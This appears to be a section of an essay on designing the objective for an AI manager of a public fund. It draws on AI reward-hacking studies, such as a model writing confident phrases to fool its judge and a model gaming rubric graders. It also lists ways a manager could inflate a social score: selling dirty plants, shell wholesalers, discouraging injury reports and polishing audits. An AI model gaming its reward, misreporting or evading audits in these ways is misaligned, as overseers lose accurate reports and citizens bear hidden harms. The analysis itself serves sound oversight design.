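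Panels do much worse when a model trains against them for a long time. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a small model on school maths and rewarded it based on how confidently a judge said its answer was correct. The model's accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, then fell sharply while the reward kept rising. It had learned to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Using the average of four judges as the reward made training smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the model found wording that most of the judges accepted.

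Training an AI manager on S for years would be more like this experiment than like a single choice among 32 options. So averaging looks worthwhile for reducing noise, but it looks like a weak defence against a persistent optimiser.

### Outcomes measured by independent instruments

Rentschler and Roberts found that giving the judge the true answers to 1% of the problems largely eliminated the collapse, and giving it the answers to 10% kept accuracy stable. Only the judge saw those answers, so the model in training probably could not tell which problems they covered.

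The reward was the logarithm of the judge's confidence, which may explain why so few answers were enough. A rise in confidence from 90% to 99% adds about 0.1 to the reward, while a fall from 90% to 0.1% subtracts about 6.8. Getting caught therefore lowered the reward roughly 70 times as much as a successful bluff raised it.

For the fund, this suggests that a modest number of true measurements could keep an easily obtained score accurate. However, few social outcomes can be checked against a single undisputed answer, as a maths problem can.

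Some evidence from companies also supports this. Toxic releases rose in years when companies only just met their earnings forecasts, but emissions of sulphur dioxide, which the authorities track in the air in real time, did not. Safety targets, which use standard definitions of injury, were among the few bonus targets that executives often missed. Data from satellites, air monitors and hospital records of work injuries would be better still, if the manager does not control the instruments or the people who maintain them.

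Proving that a score is safe to maximise takes much more data than spot checks. Afrin and Shihab propose checking each case in two independent ways, for instance with a satellite reading and an inspector's water sample. An error in a single check looks like an error that all the judges share, but using two unrelated checks makes those errors cancel on average. In their trial with 80 pairs of answers, the guarantee was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a precise one would need about 100,000 pairs.

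An S based on measured outcomes, such as emissions and injuries, also omits harms that nobody can measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor stopped taking care once speed earned a bonus, and a manager rewarded on S could similarly neglect workers' privacy or dignity. If S counts only the companies that the fund owns, the manager could also improve it by selling a dirty plant, which could keep polluting under its new owner.

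### Totals for the whole economy

A national total counts every tonne and every injury, whoever owns the plant, so selling a plant to another domestic company no longer changes S. The Oregon data centre that bought up a town's hydroelectric power would also stop counting as clean, because the country would be burning more coal than before.

A weaker version still scores companies individually but takes their trading partners into account. *Measuring ESG Risk in Supply Networks* (Arthur and Machado, 2026) gives each company a harm score from 0 to 100 and passes on to a buyer some of the harm of its suppliers, their suppliers and so on. The rater chooses how much to discount each extra step. Suppose the discount is half and a manufacturer buys from a mine with a harm score of 90. If the mine sets up a wholesaler with a harm score of 0 and sells through it, the harm passed on to the manufacturer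 falls from 90 to 45. Without a discount it would stay at 90, provided that the rater counts the worst supplier at any step.

Averaging the suppliers creates another loophole. A manufacturer with the mine and three suppliers at 10 has an average of 30. Signing up six more suppliers at 10 lowers that average to 18. Counting only the worst supplier closes the loophole, but then the manufacturer gains nothing by improving the rest. An AI manager that owns the whole chain could create wholesalers and spare suppliers at will, so totals seem safer.

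The main gap in a national total is that it omits emissions from producing imports. Suppose the fund closes a steelworks that emits 5 million tonnes of carbon and imports steel whose production emits 8 million. The national total falls by 5 million tonnes, but the world total rises by 3 million. S could include those emissions, but the figures for them are mostly estimates.

The table applies the tricks from the record to four versions of S. The entries are inferences, not test results.

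| Way to raise S | One rater | Average of raters | Measured outcomes, owned companies | National totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish pledges | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Buy cheap carbon offsets | Works | Works if raters ignore quality | Fails if S counts actual emissions | Fails if S counts actual emissions |
| Sell a dirty plant at home | Works | Works | Works if the buyer is outside the fund | Fails |
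| Replace production with imports | Works | Works | Works | Works unless S counts imports |
| Discourage workers from reporting injuries | Works | Works | Works unless S uses other records | Works unless S uses other records |

Totals also change for reasons unrelated to the manager, such as a mild winter or a recession. Suppose injuries vary by about 5% a year by chance, and the manager reduces them by 2% a year. The difference between two yearly figures then has a standard deviation of about 7%, so one year's progress can't be distinguished from chance. After ten years the improvement is close to 20%, which is large enough to detect clearly, so totals suit rewards over long periods.

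### Measures drawn afterwards and rewards paid late

Companies try to look good on the measures they know a rater will count. A fund could keep its AI manager from knowing all the measures in advance by choosing some of them after the year has ended. The nearest evidence again comes from AI training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical and scientific questions. A grading model rewarded each answer according to a checklist, and a panel of three stronger models that played no part in the training checked the results.

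With a weak grader, the reward rose steeply while the panel's score levelled off. In medicine, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the points the model newly earned early in training and 65% of those it newly earned later. With a stronger grader, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak grader often gave full marks to answers that met only half of a requirement.

A better grader did not help where the checklist was incomplete. Judges who used the checklist preferred the trained model, but judges who rated answers without it preferred the original. The gains came mainly from criteria that an answer could meet by mentioning something, while factual accuracy and relevance declined. Those criteria resemble ESG indicators that a company can meet by having a policy. A held-back measure can therefore reveal gaming only if it covers something the reward leaves out.

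Secret measures are awkward for a public fund because citizens could not check them either. The fund could instead publish a list of 200 measures and draw ten at random each January to score the year just ended. A manager that maximises its expected score would act as if all 200 counted equally, but the auditors would have to collect only ten. With fewer measures to collect, they could visit sites instead of sending questionnaires.

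Penalties need to be larger when detection is less likely. If auditors inspect 1% of plants, the penalty for a false claim has to be more than 100 times the gain, or false claims will still be profitable on average.

Delaying payment works against exaggeration that scrutiny exposes over time. If scrutiny removes half of the remaining exaggeration each year, about 3% is left after five years. In the two-action model, when appearances are easy to improve, basing pay on the figure measured after five years would raise the real share of the gain from 2.4% to about 96%. This result depends heavily on the 50% rate, which would be lower if the manager could silence critics.

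A reward given in 2035 would have to depend on what auditors had since learned about the manager's conduct in 2030. If it depended on the 2035 score, the manager could polish the reports in 2034. The manager would also have to give weight to rewards in 2035. A system that predicts the public will replace it in 2032 has no incentive to do so, much as a company that can repay its sustainability-linked bond early has little incentive to avoid the penalty. A system that gets feedback only every five years also learns slowly, whether it is learning to game S or to reduce injuries.

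### No social term

The remaining option is to set λ to zero, let the manager maximise return, and leave social aims to law and taxes. This removes every incentive to game S. In the two-action model, when improving appearances costs little, even a reward set at a twentieth of the value of real improvement leaves the public worse off than no reward.

*Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (Jensen, 2001) gives the classic argument for a single financial goal. Jensen argues that nobody can maximise two things at once, so purposeful behaviour requires one number to maximise. If there are no monopolies and no externalities (costs that fall on outsiders), society does best when each company maximises its total market value.

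The logical point allows for J = R + λS, which is also a single number. It rules out telling the manager to pursue both return and fairness without saying how to trade them off, because the manager could then defend almost any decision by citing one goal or the other. The economic point is harder to apply here because a fund that owns nearly everything would have monopoly power, and its plants would still pollute.

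In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) reply that shareholders are ordinary people who care about more than money. Someone who would spend $100 of their own money to prevent $120 of pollution should want a company they own to do the same. For charity, Hart and Zingales accept the usual view that companies should make money and let their owners do good with it, because owners can give just as well themselves. They reject that view when the same decision produces both the profit and the harm. For example, shareholders who worry about mass shootings may achieve more if Walmart stops selling high-capacity magazines than if they spend its profits on campaigns for gun control.

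Their model makes the condition exact. Suppose a dirty process earns 100 and does 20 of damage to outsiders, while a clean one earns 90 and does none. A shareholder votes for the clean process if

weight on damage > (100 − 90) ÷ 20 = 0.5

where a weight of 1 means caring about other people's losses as much as one's own. If the damage were only 10, the clean process would cost as much as it saved. No shareholder with a weight below 1 would vote for it, and Jensen's rule would give the right answer.

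The citizens who own a public fund also bear the damage its investments cause. Together they keep 90 under the clean process and 80 under the dirty one, so they should prefer the clean one even if they care only about themselves. This strengthens Hart and Zingales' case, but the argument is weaker if all the damage falls on one town, because everyone else then gains from the dirty process and can outvote the town.

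The disagreement is then about whether government can deal with the harm instead. A carbon tax of €100 a tonne would lead a return-maximising manager to make every cut that costs less than €100 a tonne, even without S. The tax would also cover companies outside the fund. Although the money would only move from one public account to another, the tax would still work as long as R measures return after tax.

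Taxes need honest measurements just as S does, and the manager would have a reason to lobby against the taxes. If its companies emit 100 million tonnes a year, persuading parliament to cut the tax by €10 a tonne would save them €1 billion a year. Hart and Zingales doubt that politics works well enough to rely on. A regulation requiring companies to treat workers with dignity would be hard to write, as they point out, but so would an S that covers it.

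In *The New Corporate Governance*, Hart and Zingales propose that shareholders vote on company policies. They argue that the broader goal of shareholder welfare also explains why some shareholders now push for actions that may lower market value. For the fund, citizens could vote on questions such as whether to close the coal plants by a certain date, and the manager would maximise return within the limits those votes set. The manager would have no score to game, but it would probably supply the cost estimates that voters rely on. Hart and Zingales acknowledge a related worry, that managers may pursue their own interests while claiming to act ethically.

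Norway's fund already combines a financial goal with ethical limits. According to NHH, under the framework proposed in October 2026, the fund should above all contribute to the welfare of present and future generations, while avoiding companies with an unacceptable risk of serious ethical breaches. Once a score meets a limit, a manager has no reason to inflate it further.

Its weakness is political. According to *Hva skjer med Oljefondets investeringer?*, a timeline by the campaign group ICAN Norge, parliament paused the ethics council's work without the usual committee stage. The Nordic Center for Sustainable Finance, quoted by Tveitdal, expects that the proposal to let financial considerations override ethical ones will weaken the fund's climate requirements in practice.

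### When one fund owns nearly everything

Ownership on this scale removes some of the tricks in the record. Moving a plant between two owned companies doesn't change a total that covers both, and damage that one company does to another owned company already lowers R.

It also makes it easier for companies to raise prices together. Hart and Zingales note that managers who maximise combined value need no agreement to do this, so competition law has nothing to prohibit. A social term could make this worse. Suppose each unit of cement costs 20 to make and does 10 of pollution damage. Buyers would take 100 units if cement were free, and they take one unit fewer for each 1 added to the price.

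| | Competing makers | One owner |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 20 | 60 |
| Units sold | 80 | 40 |
| Profit | 0 | 1,600 |
| Value to buyers above the price | 3,200 | 800 |
| Pollution damage | 800 | 400 |
| Total for citizens | 2,400 | 2,000 |

When a single owner raises the price, profit goes up and pollution halves, so both R and S improve. Citizens are still worse off by 400, because they go without cement that was worth more to them than its production cost plus the harm from its pollution. A fund could prevent this by subtracting buyers' losses from R or by forbidding its companies to coordinate prices.

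The fund would also have trouble telling whether its policies work. Researchers could measure the effect of a downgrade because other companies had not been downgraded. If one manager gives every haulier the same safety policy on the same day, there is no comparison group. Foreign companies would be a poor substitute, since they differ in many other ways.

A fund that owns every company can run experiments that outside investors cannot. It could require the manager to introduce each policy at a random half of the companies first, while an independent body counts injuries at all of them. If the policy raises scores but injuries fall no faster in that half, the fund would have reason to drop it from S. The manager must not handle the injury records, because it also directs the companies that produce them.

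### Where the comparison with companies fails

Most of this record concerns people, who have reasons to behave well that an AI manager may lack. Executives fear prison, disgrace and the end of their careers. Japanese managers raised profitability partly because a place in a share index carried status. A fine affects an AI manager only through J, and the A$12.9 million penalty Vanguard paid would barely change J for a $1 trillion fund. Employees can also object to misconduct. The DWS case began with a former executive's allegations, and a company run largely by software would have fewer people in a position to make them.

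In other respects an AI manager should be easier to control. A penalty 100 times the gain would bankrupt most executives, but designers can write a penalty of any size into J. They would have to set it carefully, because if honest errors carry the same penalty as deliberate misreporting, the manager may leave industries where injuries are hard to count. Honest fund managers may similarly drop green claims that carry too much legal risk.

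Designers can also test and correct an AI system in ways that no board can with a chief executive. They can run the same system through thousands of simulated years, change one rule and run it again. They can also keep a complete record of its instructions to companies, and retrain it when they find a fault. These tests are more useful the more closely they match the real job, and in CheatBench changing the software was enough to make one model cheat far more.

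Retraining also has a limit. Suppose 40 of 100 candidate systems game S, and tests catch 30 of them. After the fund rejects those 30, the share of gamers falls from 40% to 14% (10 of 70). The remaining ten use methods the tests cannot detect, so running the same tests again would not find them.
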